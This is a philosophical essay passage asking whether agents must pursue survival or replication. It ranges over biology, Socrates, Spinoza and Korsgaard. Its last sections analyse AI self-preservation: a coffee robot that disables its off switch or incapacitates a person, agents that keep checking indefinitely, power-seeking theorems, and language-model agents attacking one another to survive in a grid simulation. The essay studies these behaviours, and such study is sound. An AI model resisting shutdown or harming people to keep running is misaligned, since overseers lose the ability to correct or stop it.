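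Researchers have found many mutant lines of this kind in healthy people. In 2015 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 74 genes in 234 small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people. They estimated that between 18% and 32% of the cells carried mutations that had helped them spread. In 2018 the same group examined the oesophagus, the tube between the throat and the stomach, in nine donors aged 20 to 75. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12% to 80% of the cells in the lining had mutations in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 2% to 37% had mutations in *TP53*. Both genes are also often mutated in cancers.

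These people did not have cancer of the oesophagus. *NOTCH1* mutations were several times more common in the normal lining than in oesophageal cancers, so a mutation that helps a cell spread through healthy tissue does not necessarily help it form a tumour. Some mutant clones may even protect the body. Bartomeu Colom and colleagues found that mutant clones in mice could crowd out small, emerging tumours. The figures are good evidence that cells which keep dividing spread at the expense of cells which stop, but cancer usually requires several further changes.

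Bodies hold back this kind of selection in several ways:

- The protein p53, which *TP53* encodes, can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it kill itself. Losing p53 is therefore an advantage to the cell and a danger to the body.
- Most human cells can divide only a limited number of times, because the protective ends of their chromosomes get shorter at each division. Most cancers reactivate an enzyme that rebuilds the ends.
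- In the gut, the cells that keep dividing sit at the bottom of small pits, and their descendants move up and fall off within days. A mutation in one of those descendants usually falls off with it.
- Immune cells kill some abnormal cells.
- A new body grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells start with the same genes. A mutant skin cell can take over a patch of skin, but it can't pass its mutation on to the next generation.

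These controls resemble worker policing. In *Fruit of Preterition*, the blogger charlesr-w argues that cooperating replicators can become a new individual if they exclude cheats from outside, police cheats within the group and suppress competition among themselves. The group then reproduces as a whole, and selection can act on it as a unit.

The post also gives a simple model of why policing is never perfect. Suppose a part can gain a reproductive advantage of s by cheating, which reduces the reproduction of the whole by r × s. Selection is too noisy to detect differences much smaller than one divided by the size of the population. The cheating can therefore evolve and persist when

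1/N_part ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N_whole)

where N_part and N_whole are the numbers of parts and wholes. With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and r at 0.1, this range runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model is a rough one, and it fits parts that pass from one generation to the next, such as genes, better than it fits cancer cells. But bodies do seem to have a similar weakness. Many cancers appear late in life, when they make little difference to how many children a person has, so selection for better defences against them is weak.

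### Common as parts, rare as lineages

Cells that die without leaving descendants are common. An adult human replaces roughly 330 billion cells a day. More than four fifths of human cells, by number, are red blood cells, which have no nucleus, cannot divide and last about four months. Few people would call a red blood cell an agent, but neutrophils are better candidates, and the body makes about 100 billion of them a day.

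The selection argument is consistent with this, because it implies that agents that neither survive nor leave descendants will be rare only if nothing keeps producing them. A honeybee queen in summer may lay 1,500 eggs a day, and her workers live for about five weeks. The number of workers should then settle at about 1,500 × 35, or 52,500, which is realistic for a large colony. Almost every bee in the hive will die without offspring, but if the colony survives, there will be just as many next summer.

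We should not expect to find a wild population of only worker bees or neutrophils, because they would soon disappear without a queen or a body to replace them. So stopping agents can be common as members of something that replicates, but they can't form lasting lineages of their own.

Some cancers, by contrast, have become independent lineages. One tumour that spreads between dogs during mating consists of cells descended from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Its cells no longer depend on the survival of any particular dog. A neutrophil from the original dog would have died within days, however many bacteria it caught.

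### Is the real agent a gene, a colony or a body?

A defender of the constitutive claims can reply that we have been looking at the wrong agents. The colony outlives the worker and produces new colonies, the body outlives the neutrophil and may have children, and copies of the genes survive in every case. If the real agent is the colony, the body or the gene, perhaps agents do pursue survival and replicate.

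The version about genes comes from Dawkins, who described bodies as "survival machines" that genes build. This view helps explain why honeybee stings have barbs. The gene that survives a worker's death is a sequence that exists in many bodies at once, since the molecules in her own body perish with her. The sequence becomes more or less common over generations because of what its carriers do, but it doesn't detect a bear or chase it when it runs. Dawkins explicitly denied that genes have conscious purposes, and in the working sense of "agent", a gene is a much worse candidate than the bee.

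A colony is a better candidate. When half a honeybee colony leaves to start a new one, its scouts inspect possible homes and report on them by dancing, and the swarm usually settles on a good site. Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms five nest boxes on an island with no natural nest sites, and the swarms chose the best box in four of five trials. No single bee makes this decision, so we can reasonably call the swarm an agent. But the scout that found the box can still be an agent too, just as each soldier in an army can be trying to do something while the army as a whole has a strategy.

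To decide which level to look at, Okasha uses "unity of purpose". He argues that it makes sense to treat something as an agent with a goal only if its evolved traits all contribute to the same overall goal. A body usually passes this test, but part of it can work against the rest. For example, some genes get into more than half of a male's sperm by disabling sperm that lack them, even if this makes him less fertile.

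Okasha's test gives a reason to treat the colony as an agent, but no good reason to stop treating the worker bee as one. Her eyes, wings, memory and sting work together at least as well as the parts of a solitary bee do. They mostly serve the colony's reproduction rather than her own, but unity of purpose does not require the purpose to be selfish. The colony may be less unified than she is, since its workers sometimes lay eggs and destroy one another's.

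The defender also has to move in different directions for different cases. For the neutrophil, he moves up to the body. If the body is a mule's, it survives but cannot replicate, so he has to move down to the mule's genes or up to the population of horses and donkeys. For the torpedo, he has to include the engineers. Everything that selection produces, and everything those products build, has some replicator in its history or surroundings. If the defender may choose the level after seeing which things survive and replicate, he can always find a level at which something does, and no agent could count against his claim.

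To avoid this, he would have to say which things are agents before asking whether they survive or replicate. He could use the tests applied to the torpedo, such as whether the system corrects its errors and controls its own parts, and add unity of purpose. The swarm does well on these tests, but the worker and the neutrophil do too, so this version of the constitutive claim can be tested and fails.

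A defender might instead make a weaker claim, that every agent acts by the norms of some self-maintaining system, which need not be the agent itself. The worker would then act by the norms of her colony, and the neutrophil by those of the body. This claim is substantive and could be true of everything that natural selection has produced. But accepting it means giving up the idea that an agent must pursue its own survival. It also weakens the case against the torpedo, which critics excluded because its goal came from someone else. If a worker bee can be an agent while serving a colony's needs, it is unclear why a torpedo that serves a navy's needs can't be one too.

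## A person who puts an end above their own life

A worker bee that stings a bear presumably doesn't know that the sting will kill her. People can know that an action will end their lives and still choose it for something they value more. In *Crito*, Plato describes Socrates making this choice after listening to the case for staying alive.

### Socrates in prison

An Athenian court has sentenced Socrates to death, and he must die the day after a ship due from Delos arrives. His friend Crito visits before dawn with an escape plan. The informers are cheap to bribe, another friend has brought money from Thebes, and people in Thessaly will protect Socrates. Crito adds that by staying, Socrates would betray his own life and abandon his children.

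Socrates answers that "not life, but a good life, is to be chiefly valued", and that a good life is a just one. If escaping would be wrong, death "must not be allowed to enter into the calculation". He argues that people should never do wrong, even in return for a wrong, and that escaping would be wrong for two reasons. He has lived in Athens for seventy years although he was free to leave, which amounts to an agreement to obey its laws, and no city can last if individuals overturn the decisions of its courts.

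Socrates ranks justice strictly above survival. Survival could help him choose between two just options, but no amount of extra life could make an unjust option better than a just one. He says he will try to escape if that is clearly right, and he asks Crito to persuade him. He therefore passes the strict test that the ordinary torpedo failed, because he would act differently if he thought his actions had different effects.

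Socrates' age may matter, since he says that a man as old as he is shouldn't complain about dying. But Crito points out that other old men do complain, and the principle Socrates relies on doesn't mention age. His choice also did not depend on expecting an afterlife, since in Plato's *Apology* he says that death is either like a dreamless sleep or a journey to another place, and that he has no reason to fear either. Many people who expected no afterlife have also died for a cause.

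Socrates is a clear counterexample to the view that survival is every agent's highest goal. He is a less clear counterexample to the view that every agent pursues survival to some extent, since he had looked after himself for seventy years, but his last hour is better evidence against it. In the *Phaedo*, Plato's account of the day Socrates died, Crito urges him to wait, because the sun is still on the mountains and other prisoners eat and drink before they take the poison. Socrates asks for it at once because he thinks he would gain nothing by waiting. His heart is still beating, but he is reasoning and making decisions without trying to live even another hour.

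### Spinoza's argument that everything strives to persevere

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza would have denied that anyone can choose death by his own nature. Part 3 of his *Ethics* (1677) claims that each thing strives to persevere in its being (proposition 6) and that this striving is its essence (proposition 7). His claim is older and much broader than Jonas's view that organisms have goals because they must keep rebuilding themselves, since it also covers rocks and tables.

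In Spinoza's sense, a thing strives to do whatever it will do unless an external cause prevents it. Della Rocca explains in *Perseverance, Power, and Eternity* that such striving need not be psychological. A moving body, for example, strives to keep moving.

Roughly, Spinoza argues as follows:

1. A thing's definition states its essence, which makes it the thing it is. Nothing in the essence could destroy the thing.
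2. So only an external cause can destroy a thing (proposition 4).
3. Two things that can destroy each other cannot be in the same subject. If they were, the subject would contain something that could destroy it (proposition 5).
4. Particular things express the power of God, which for Spinoza is the power of nature as a whole (from part 1).
5. So each thing opposes whatever could destroy it, and strives to persevere as far as it can (proposition 6).

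The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict de Spinoza* describes a gap between the first two steps. A thing's definition covers only its essence, but the thing also has other properties. The definition of a human being doesn't mention weak arteries, but a man's weak artery can still burst and kill him.

The most famous criticism concerns the last step. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett accepted that a thing must be unlike anything that would destroy it. But according to Viljanen's *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, Bennett saw no way to infer from this that a thing exerts itself against anything that would destroy it. A sandcastle, for example, may stand for as long as nothing disturbs it, but it does nothing to save itself when the tide comes in. In *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire*, Lin finds a similar objection in a 1699 letter by Leibniz.

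Lin's discussion makes it possible to separate three claims:

- Nothing a thing does by its own nature destroys it.
- Everything a thing does by its own nature helps to preserve it.
- A thing does everything it can to preserve itself.

Lin thinks that propositions 4 and 5 support only the first claim, but that Spinoza needs the third because Spinoza later predicts what people will do from what would help them. A thing could be active all day without affecting its chances of survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza’s Psychological Theory* (2001) similarly points out that failing to strive for survival is different from striving for destruction. The contingent claim depends only on this difference, because it is the claim that an agent could pursue its goal without trying to cause or prevent its own destruction.

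### Three defences of Spinoza

Lin agrees with the critics that propositions 4 and 5 are not enough, but thinks Spinoza has a better argument in the premise about God's power. Many philosophers of the time believed that a cause gives something of itself to its effects. If God's power produces particular things, they must have some of that power, so they actively do what they can. Viljanen also thinks this premise explains why things resist destruction.

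This is probably closer to what Spinoza meant, since he does cite the premise. But it makes the doctrine depend on his theology. Someone who doesn't think a sandcastle expresses God's power has been given no reason to think it strives. It is also unclear why a thing has to use its power to preserve itself, when Socrates apparently uses his to keep an agreement.

Don Garrett, another scholar of Spinoza, defends the argument by explaining what Spinoza means by being "in" something. In Viljanen's account of Garrett's reading, a quality is in a thing only to the extent that the thing's own essence produces it. If years of bad food caused the weak artery, its weakness is not fully "in" the man, even though the artery is inside his body. This closes the gap between the first two steps, but it makes the argument about the man's essence, when the question was what the whole man would do.

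Della Rocca criticised Spinoza's argument in 1996 but now defends the doctrine. He answers obvious counterexamples, such as a burning candle or a time bomb, by pointing to outside causes, since somebody had to light the candle and set the bomb. He then imagines an "essential time bomb", which ceases to exist after exactly 15 minutes because of its essence alone. If such a thing is possible, a stopping agent could end by its own nature.

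Della Rocca argues that the bomb's essence can't by itself determine when the bomb will end. Spinoza holds that for every finite thing there is a more powerful one, so something could always keep the bomb in existence for a sixteenth minute.

This argument seems to prove too much. If there is always something more powerful that could destroy a thing, its essence alone can't determine that it will last. Della Rocca avoids this problem by saying that a thing strives to do what it will do *unless external causes prevent it*. But in that sense, the bomb can also strive to end after 15 minutes.

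Della Rocca also suggests that any particular time limit, such as 15 minutes rather than 25, would be arbitrary, whereas Spinoza thought that everything has an explanation. He admits that this argument needs more work, because an opponent could reply that essences don't need explaining. A simpler reply is that the limit isn't arbitrary for an agent with an achievement goal, such as one that exists to deliver a message and ends when it has done so.

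### Seneca and the meaning of "external"

In a note to proposition 20 of part 4, which *of suicide spinoza vs stoics* (2009) quotes, Spinoza says that nobody kills himself "from the necessity of his own nature". He describes three ways in which external causes can lead to suicide. Someone may twist a man's hand so that he turns his sword on himself. A tyrant may order a man's death, as Nero did with the Roman philosopher Seneca, who opened his veins, choosing "a lesser evil to avoid a greater". Or hidden external causes may affect a man's imagination and body so much that he takes on a different nature.

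The man with the twisted hand doesn't act, just as a rat doesn't act when a scientist moves its paw. Seneca does act, but he is a poor test of the doctrine, because Nero's soldiers would presumably have killed him if he had refused. He could choose only how to die, and an agent whose highest goal was survival might have made the same choice.

Socrates is a better test because he could have lived. Athens imprisoned him, but his friends could have got him out, and he stayed because he himself judged that leaving would be unjust. To fit him into the doctrine, Spinoza would have to count this judgement as an external cause.

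Spinoza could reply that Socrates' commitment to justice came from outside him, since his parents and city taught him what justice is. But they also taught him which plants are poisonous. If everything people learn from others is external to them, then so is much of what keeps them alive, and their own nature no longer seems to be what makes them persevere.

He could say instead that the judgement is external to Socrates' essence. Whether this makes the doctrine empty depends on how we identify the essence. Proposition 4 can be tested if "external" means "outside the body", but then it seems to be false, because the octopus's optic glands, which bring about her death, are in her head. If "external" means "outside the essence", and we exclude from the essence anything that leads to death, no possible case could count against the proposition. It would then mean only that agents pursue survival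 except when something leads them not to, and people who hold the contingent claim can agree with that.

Spinoza could avoid this by saying what a person's essence is before looking at how the person dies. He thinks people are most themselves when they act on reason. But Socrates gives his reasons at length and invites Crito to refute them. If acting on reason makes behaviour a person's own, Socrates' decision to stay seems as much his own as any decision could be.

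Survival is also a less universal goal in some of Spinoza's own examples than in his doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a note about greedy people who think only of money and ambitious people who think only of esteem, obsessions that Spinoza calls kinds of madness. A miser who wants only money doesn't consciously want it as a means to survival. The encyclopedia concludes that Spinoza probably thought most people consciously seek to preserve themselves most of the time, and want other things when their ideas are confused. On that reading, someone with a different conscious goal can still be an agent, even if Spinoza thinks that person is making a mistake.

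The doctrine could still be useful, since the encyclopedia suggests that proposition 4 might define what counts as a single object. Anything that seems to destroy itself would then be at least two things, one of which destroys the other. Socrates would count as two things because he accepts death. That is odd, since he seems less divided than most of us and acts on one principle. It would be much easier to describe a man who ran away against his own judgement as two people with conflicting aims.

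### Korsgaard on what an agent has to keep together

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes this kind of unity essential to agency. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that people make themselves into agents by acting. Her argument is roughly this:

1. A movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole. If it comes only from something in her, such as a spasm or a craving, she has not acted.
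2. A person can have several desires at once that conflict.
3. If the strongest desire simply wins, the movement comes from that desire and not from her as a whole.
4. She acts as a whole only if she chooses by a principle that she accepts as her own.
5. So a person who acts has to unify herself under principles, and in doing so she makes herself an agent.

Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks these principles ultimately include the principles of morality. Many philosophers who accept some of her argument reject that part. This disagreement doesn't matter here, because either way an agent has to maintain something, much as it does on the views based on survival.

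Korsgaard thinks that for an animal, this is largely its own life. She follows Aristotle in holding that a living thing's activity keeps it the kind of thing it is. For a person, it is a unified will. People value themselves and think their lives worth living under what she calls practical identities, such as being a mother, a doctor or a citizen. She argues in an earlier book that giving up the most important of these can be as bad as death or worse.

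Preserving a unified will and staying alive usually go together, because a dead person has no will, but they can conflict. Socrates has reasons to leave, including his children, his friends' feelings and perhaps some fear. If he left because these overpowered his judgement, he would live, but on Korsgaard's view it would be doubtful whether *he* had decided to go. By staying, he keeps his will unified until he dies.

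Socrates would not do better to escape and be unified again in Thessaly, even though he loses his unity a day or two later if he stays. Unity is more like keeping a promise than like something to store up. A man can't keep his promise by breaking it today so that he'll be alive to keep other promises next year.

Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the argument. A smoker who has resolved to quit may find one shop closed and walk on to another. Her will is divided, but she is plainly pursuing cigarettes, and in the broad working sense she is an agent. Korsgaard can say that the smoker's action is defective, since she thinks actions can be better or worse as actions. This is reasonable, but it makes unity a standard for acting well rather than something every agent has. Even if Korsgaard is right, her view doesn't support the constitutive claim about survival. On her view agency depends on maintaining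 something, but maintaining it can require the agent to accept death.

### Choosing not to have children

Socrates had three sons, and Crito says that a man shouldn't have children unless he is willing to raise and educate them. Socrates groups this duty with money and reputation, and holds that none of them can outweigh justice. But he had already reproduced, so we can learn little from his death about whether replication is necessary to agency.

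People who choose to have no children are better evidence. A nun may take a vow of celibacy at twenty and keep it for sixty years while she runs a school and learns languages. Nobody would think her less of an agent for it. A couple who use contraception successfully for decades also show some competence, since avoiding children is one of their goals.

The mule has no choice about being sterile, so a defender of the replication requirement could call it a defective member of a kind that reproduces. That reply is hard to apply to people who can have children and decide not to. Kauffman's definition requires only the ability to reproduce, so it would count the nun as an agent while she is young. But it would also imply that a man stops being an agent when his vasectomy succeeds, although he planned the operation and still pursues goals after it.

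A selected-effects theorist can reply that the man's ability to make plans exists because it helped his ancestors reproduce. That is probably true, but it explains where the ability came from, and he is using it to make sure he doesn't reproduce.

### How far human goals have moved from what selection favours

Contraception is also the standard example in a dispute about human evolution. Some writers on AI argue that natural selection favoured genetic fitness for millions of years and produced creatures that don't care about it. People evolved hunger and sexual desire, which led to children in the past. When people became able to work out what would spread their genes, they invented condoms rather than pursuing that goal. The writers take this as a warning that training an AI system to do something may not make it *want* to do it.

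Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks this underestimates how well humans match what selection favours. She argues that selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, durable rocks and ideas that people remember. Humans may have fewer children than they could, but humanity, or something important about it, has a good chance of lasting a very long time and spreading beyond the Earth. She admits that humanity could also destroy itself, and that a species obsessed with its own survival might do better.

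*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* reaches a similar conclusion by counting copies of human genes, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well by this measure as a typical species of great ape. It also argues that if intelligence usually turned creatures away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose members had stopped having children. This second argument is weak because a species that died out soon after becoming intelligent might leave little behind, and we have only one clear example of a species with advanced technology.

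The main objection in the comments below the essay is that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that have a large number of copies. One commenter imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes every member of the species reproduce less as the gene spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carriers always have 2% more offspring than non-carriers, but that everyone has 10% fewer once the whole species carries the gene. The gene's share rises in every generation, but a population that used to be stable ends up shrinking by about 8% a generation (1.02 × 0.9 = 0.918). Selection can therefore favour a gene that leads to its own extinction.

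By this standard, people who could have more children and choose not to are not doing what selection favours. The essay's author replies that a standard which counts extinction as success can't be right, and that selection also acts on groups and species. The commenters answer that selection within species is much stronger. Their argument seems better, because extinction is a bad result only for someone who wanted the species to last, and selection has no goals.

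Another objection, which also applies to Grace, is that if we decide what a process favoured by looking at what it produced, we can never find that it failed. Her broad definition also covers quartz on a beach, so it wasn't invented for humans. But it counts almost anything that lasts as a success, so it can't tell us much about what human beings want.

Other commenters expect the gap to close. If some people choose small families and others choose larger ones, those with larger families will leave more descendants, and any inherited desire for children will become more common. This is the selection argument applied to people. It may be right in the long run, but, as one reply points out, culture can change family size much faster than genes can. The argument also predicts only how common childless people will be, and they can still be born to parents who wanted children.

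Whichever measure is right, it applies to genes or to the species, and neither side claims that most people aim for a high score. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* does suggest that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, consciously pursue something like it. But its author, who was about to become a parent, says in a footnote that the child was planned "for reasons I cannot fully yet articulate".

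If some people do make having descendants an end in itself, this shows that humans can adopt that goal, but others reject it. The same is true of survival. An engineer gave the torpedo its goal, and the fasting octopus probably doesn't know that she will die caring for her eggs. Socrates, also a product of natural selection, knew he was about to die and could have escaped, but he thought something else mattered more.

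## Artificial agents given a task that ends

A program that renames a folder of photographs changes each file name and then halts. The operating system clears it from memory, and the program does nothing to prevent this. It is hardly an agent, because it follows the same steps whatever happens. A coding agent built on a language model is a better candidate. If someone asks it to fix a bug, it reads the code, makes a change and runs the tests, and if they fail, it tries something else. Once they pass, it reports what it did and the run ends, though the model still exists and can be used for another run.

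The coding agent, like the torpedo, gets its goal from someone else and stops when it has achieved it. But the agent can also work out what might prevent it from succeeding, including someone switching it off, while the torpedo cannot. It could therefore have a reason to protect itself, even though it has no evolved fear of death and no engineer told it to survive.

### The robot that fetches coffee

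In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will have them unless something specifically counteracts them. His example was a chess-playing robot. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off. The idea that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals is now called instrumental convergence.

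Russell makes the same point in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* about a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid death because "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead", not because death is bad in itself.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against this kind of worry in a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They said that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems need not have one because they did not. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the online argument that followed. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell's reply that a machine can act to protect itself without such an instinct. He imagined a simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and pressing a button would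 incapacitate that person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button.

Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering the coffee and no value to anything else. There is a 0.2 chance that someone switches it off before it finishes, and otherwise it is sure to succeed. Disabling the switch at the start would raise its chance of success from 0.8 to 1, so that is worth up to 0.2. If the risk is spread evenly over the trip, the remaining risk at the halfway point is about 0.11, and disabling the switch is then worth at most that much. After the robot delivers the coffee, disabling the switch is worth nothing.

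Preventing a switch-off can also have little value before the robot finishes. If there is a 0.9 chance that someone else would bring the coffee, switching the robot off lowers the chance that the coffee arrives by only a tenth as much, so preventing this is worth 0.02. Russell's robot is certain to press the button only because pressing it has no downside. If tampering with the switch has a 0.25 chance of breaking the robot, it does better to leave the switch alone, since tampering gives it a 0.75 chance of bringing the coffee and leaving the switch alone gives it 0.8.

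The same reasoning can lead an agent to replicate. Omohundro pointed out that a system can protect itself by making copies, so that losing one does not end the project. If the robot could send a second robot on the same errand, with an independent 0.2 chance of being switched off, the probability that both fail would be 0.04. Making the copy would therefore raise the chance of success by 0.16, from 0.8 to 0.96. But once the coffee arrives, neither robot has a reason to make another copy.

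None of this applies to an agent that can't represent that someone might switch it off. Ordinary chess programs play better than any human but do nothing to protect themselves. They search through chess moves, and unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so more computing power would not lead them to prevent it. *Fetch The Coffee!* similarly distinguishes a machine with a hand-written routine for fetching coffee from a general planner that has to work out how to get it. Only the planner has a way to discover that its off switch matters.

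The means-end argument explains why some agents would protect themselves even though they did not evolve, which LeCun and Zador overlooked. But it also explains fairly exactly when they would stop. It therefore supports the contingent claim, unless an agent's task is for some reason never really over.

### An agent that never stops checking

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason why an agent might keep working after its task seems finished. *Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group on the book, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always do a little better by making more certain that there are ten, so it never stops.

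Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Checking makes success more likely only if the agent can fix the mistakes it finds, for example by making another paperclip when it counts nine instead of ten. If each round of checking would find and fix 90% of the remaining possible failures, the first round raises the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The second adds 0.0009, and the third 0.00009. The total gain can't exceed 0.01, but every round adds something, so if checking has no downside, the agent will keep checking forever.

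An agent with an achievement goal may therefore not stop, even though the goal can be completed. It also keeps a small reason to protect itself. If there is a 0.2 probability that someone will switch it off before its first check, preventing this is worth 0.2 × 0.009, or 0.0018. That is less than a hundredth of what preventing a shutdown was worth before the agent made the paperclips, but an agent with no other goal would still prevent it if doing so had no downside.

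Several ways of designing the goal avoid the problem, at least in part:

- A price on effort. If each round of checking costs the agent 0.001, the first round is worth doing and the second is not. The price has to cover everything the agent could use, or it may find a kind of checking that nobody thought to charge for.
- A deadline. If the goal is to have milk on the doorstep by nine o'clock, nothing the agent does at five past nine can make a difference. It still has a reason to check before nine, and it could have one afterwards if it doubted its clock.
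- A threshold. The goal could count as met once the agent is 99% sure of success. This allows the agent to stop but does not make it stop, because an agent that keeps checking meets the threshold too.
- A fixed ending. The designer can tell the agent to make the paperclips, count them once and halt. It can be as clever as it likes about making them, but it doesn't go on comparing outcomes afterwards.

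Coding agents usually have something like the fixed ending. A run ends when the model reports that the work is done or reaches a limit on time or cost, even though another hour of tests might have found another bug. Bostrom's agent is possible, but it keeps running because its goal was specified as maximising a probability with no limit on the resources it uses. An agent can pursue a goal competently without that specification.

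### Do most goals give a reason to stay on?

Bostrom claimed only that certain instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, quotes this claim and challenges the arguments that rely on it to conclude that AI systems will seek power. Even if Bostrom's claim is true, it does not show that agency requires these instrumental goals, because it does not cover all final goals.

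*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to make the claim precise. It models the world as a set of states, with a reward for being in each one. An agent may eventually reach a state it can never leave, such as shutdown. If the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, its total reward depends mostly on where it ends up.

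Suppose an agent can either shut down now or stay on and choose between three other end states. Assign four different rewards to the four end states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of these assignments, so the agent does best to stay on in the other three quarters. With 99 other end states, it would do best to stay on in 99% of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove much more generally that most reward functions favour keeping options open when the environment has the right symmetries.

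These results treat shutdown as one end state among many, no more likely than the others to have a high reward. That is reasonable if we know nothing about an agent's goal, but people don't choose reward functions at random. To a robot that cares only about coffee, "coffee delivered, robot on" and "coffee delivered, robot off" are equally good, and a random assignment of rewards would almost never make them exactly equal. A designer can also deliberately give shutdown the highest reward. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, says that the participants in the 2019 debate should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective. A theorem about most reward functions is useful evidence about that probability, but it allows for exceptions, and a single exception is enough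 for the contingent claim.

### Agents that accept shutdown, and agents that want it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes one way to build an agent that may let itself be switched off. In the paper's model, a person can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first. A robot that takes its goal for granted has a reason to disable the switch, unless the person is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure what its actions are worth to the person may have a reason to leave the switch working.

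To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that the robot's plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −2, and that the owner knows which value it has.

- If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4.
- If it leaves the switch working, the owner stops the plan only when it is harmful, and the expected value is 0.8.

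Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 1, but the owner mistakenly stops one good plan in ten. Leaving the switch working is worth 0.9 on average, while disabling it is worth 1. If the owner never makes mistakes, both options are worth 1 and the robot has no reason to interfere.

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants is still an agent in the broad working sense, since it makes plans and carries them out. It lets its owner switch it off halfway through a task because the owner's decision to do so is evidence about what the owner wants. This reason weakens as the robot learns more. Once it is nearly certain what the owner wants, the risk that the owner will switch it off by mistake begins to outweigh what it could learn from the owner's decision.

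In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. An engineer would make shutdown depend on doing something useful. For example, a robot's owner could press the off switch only after the robot brings coffee. The robot would then fetch coffee as a means to being shut down, which reverses Omohundro's argument. Goldstein and Robinson also think this goal would make dangerous abilities easier to detect, because a system that became able to bypass its controls would use that ability to shut itself down.

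The robot might find a quicker way to make its owner press the switch, such as threatening somebody. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this problem of manipulation and argue that designers can overcome it. The wording of the goal also matters, because "shut down once" is an achievement goal, while "stay off for ever" is a maintenance goal that outlasts the agent. A robot with the maintenance goal would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it back on, and it would have to act before it shut down.

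A shutdown-seeking agent would be about as clear a case of a stopping agent as anyone could design, because it would act competently to bring about its own shutdown. Those who hold that survival is necessary to agency could still argue, as they do about the torpedo, that its goal belongs to its engineers, but not that its competence depends on wanting to continue.

### What language-model agents do

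Researchers can use language models to study what artificial agents do when their survival is at stake. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models into a 30-by-30 grid version of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents roam a grid collecting sugar. An agent used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed still, and gained 50 from an energy source. Agents could also share energy, kill neighbours to take theirs, or use 150 units to produce a new agent. The models were never instructed to survive, but they were told that an agent that ran out of energy would "die".

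No one told the GPT-4o-mini agents to reproduce, but their population grew exponentially over 200 steps when energy was plentiful. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this shows an intrinsic drive to reproduce. The evidence is weak, because the model had to choose from a short list of actions that included "reproduce" at every step, and the researchers tried this experiment with only one model.

In another experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Killing the other could extend an agent's life by at most about 20 steps. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version with one added sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game.

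In the experiment most relevant to tasks that end, each agent received instructions to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition and led through poison in the other, where the instructions included a warning that an agent stepping on the poison would die soon. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model kept to the task, and the percentage in which it attacked the other agent in the earlier experiment.

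| Model | Kept to task, safe | Kept to task, poison | Attacked | Attacked, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33 | 83 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83 | 50 | 0 |

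The table does not support a conclusion as strong as Masumori and Ikegami's, which is that all the models showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour and that some have genuine survival instincts. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided the poison in most trials, but when energy was scarce it gave some of its own away in 83% of trials. The three models that always kept to the task despite the poison were among the larger ones, and Masumori and Ikegami suggest that stronger goal-directed behaviour overrode self-preservation. If so, more capable agents were less likely to put survival first, though GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern.

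The experiment was also small. Masumori and Ikegami don't say how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit six trials of each kind. Three models dropped from 100% to 33%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the differences between individual models could easily change in a larger study. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since.

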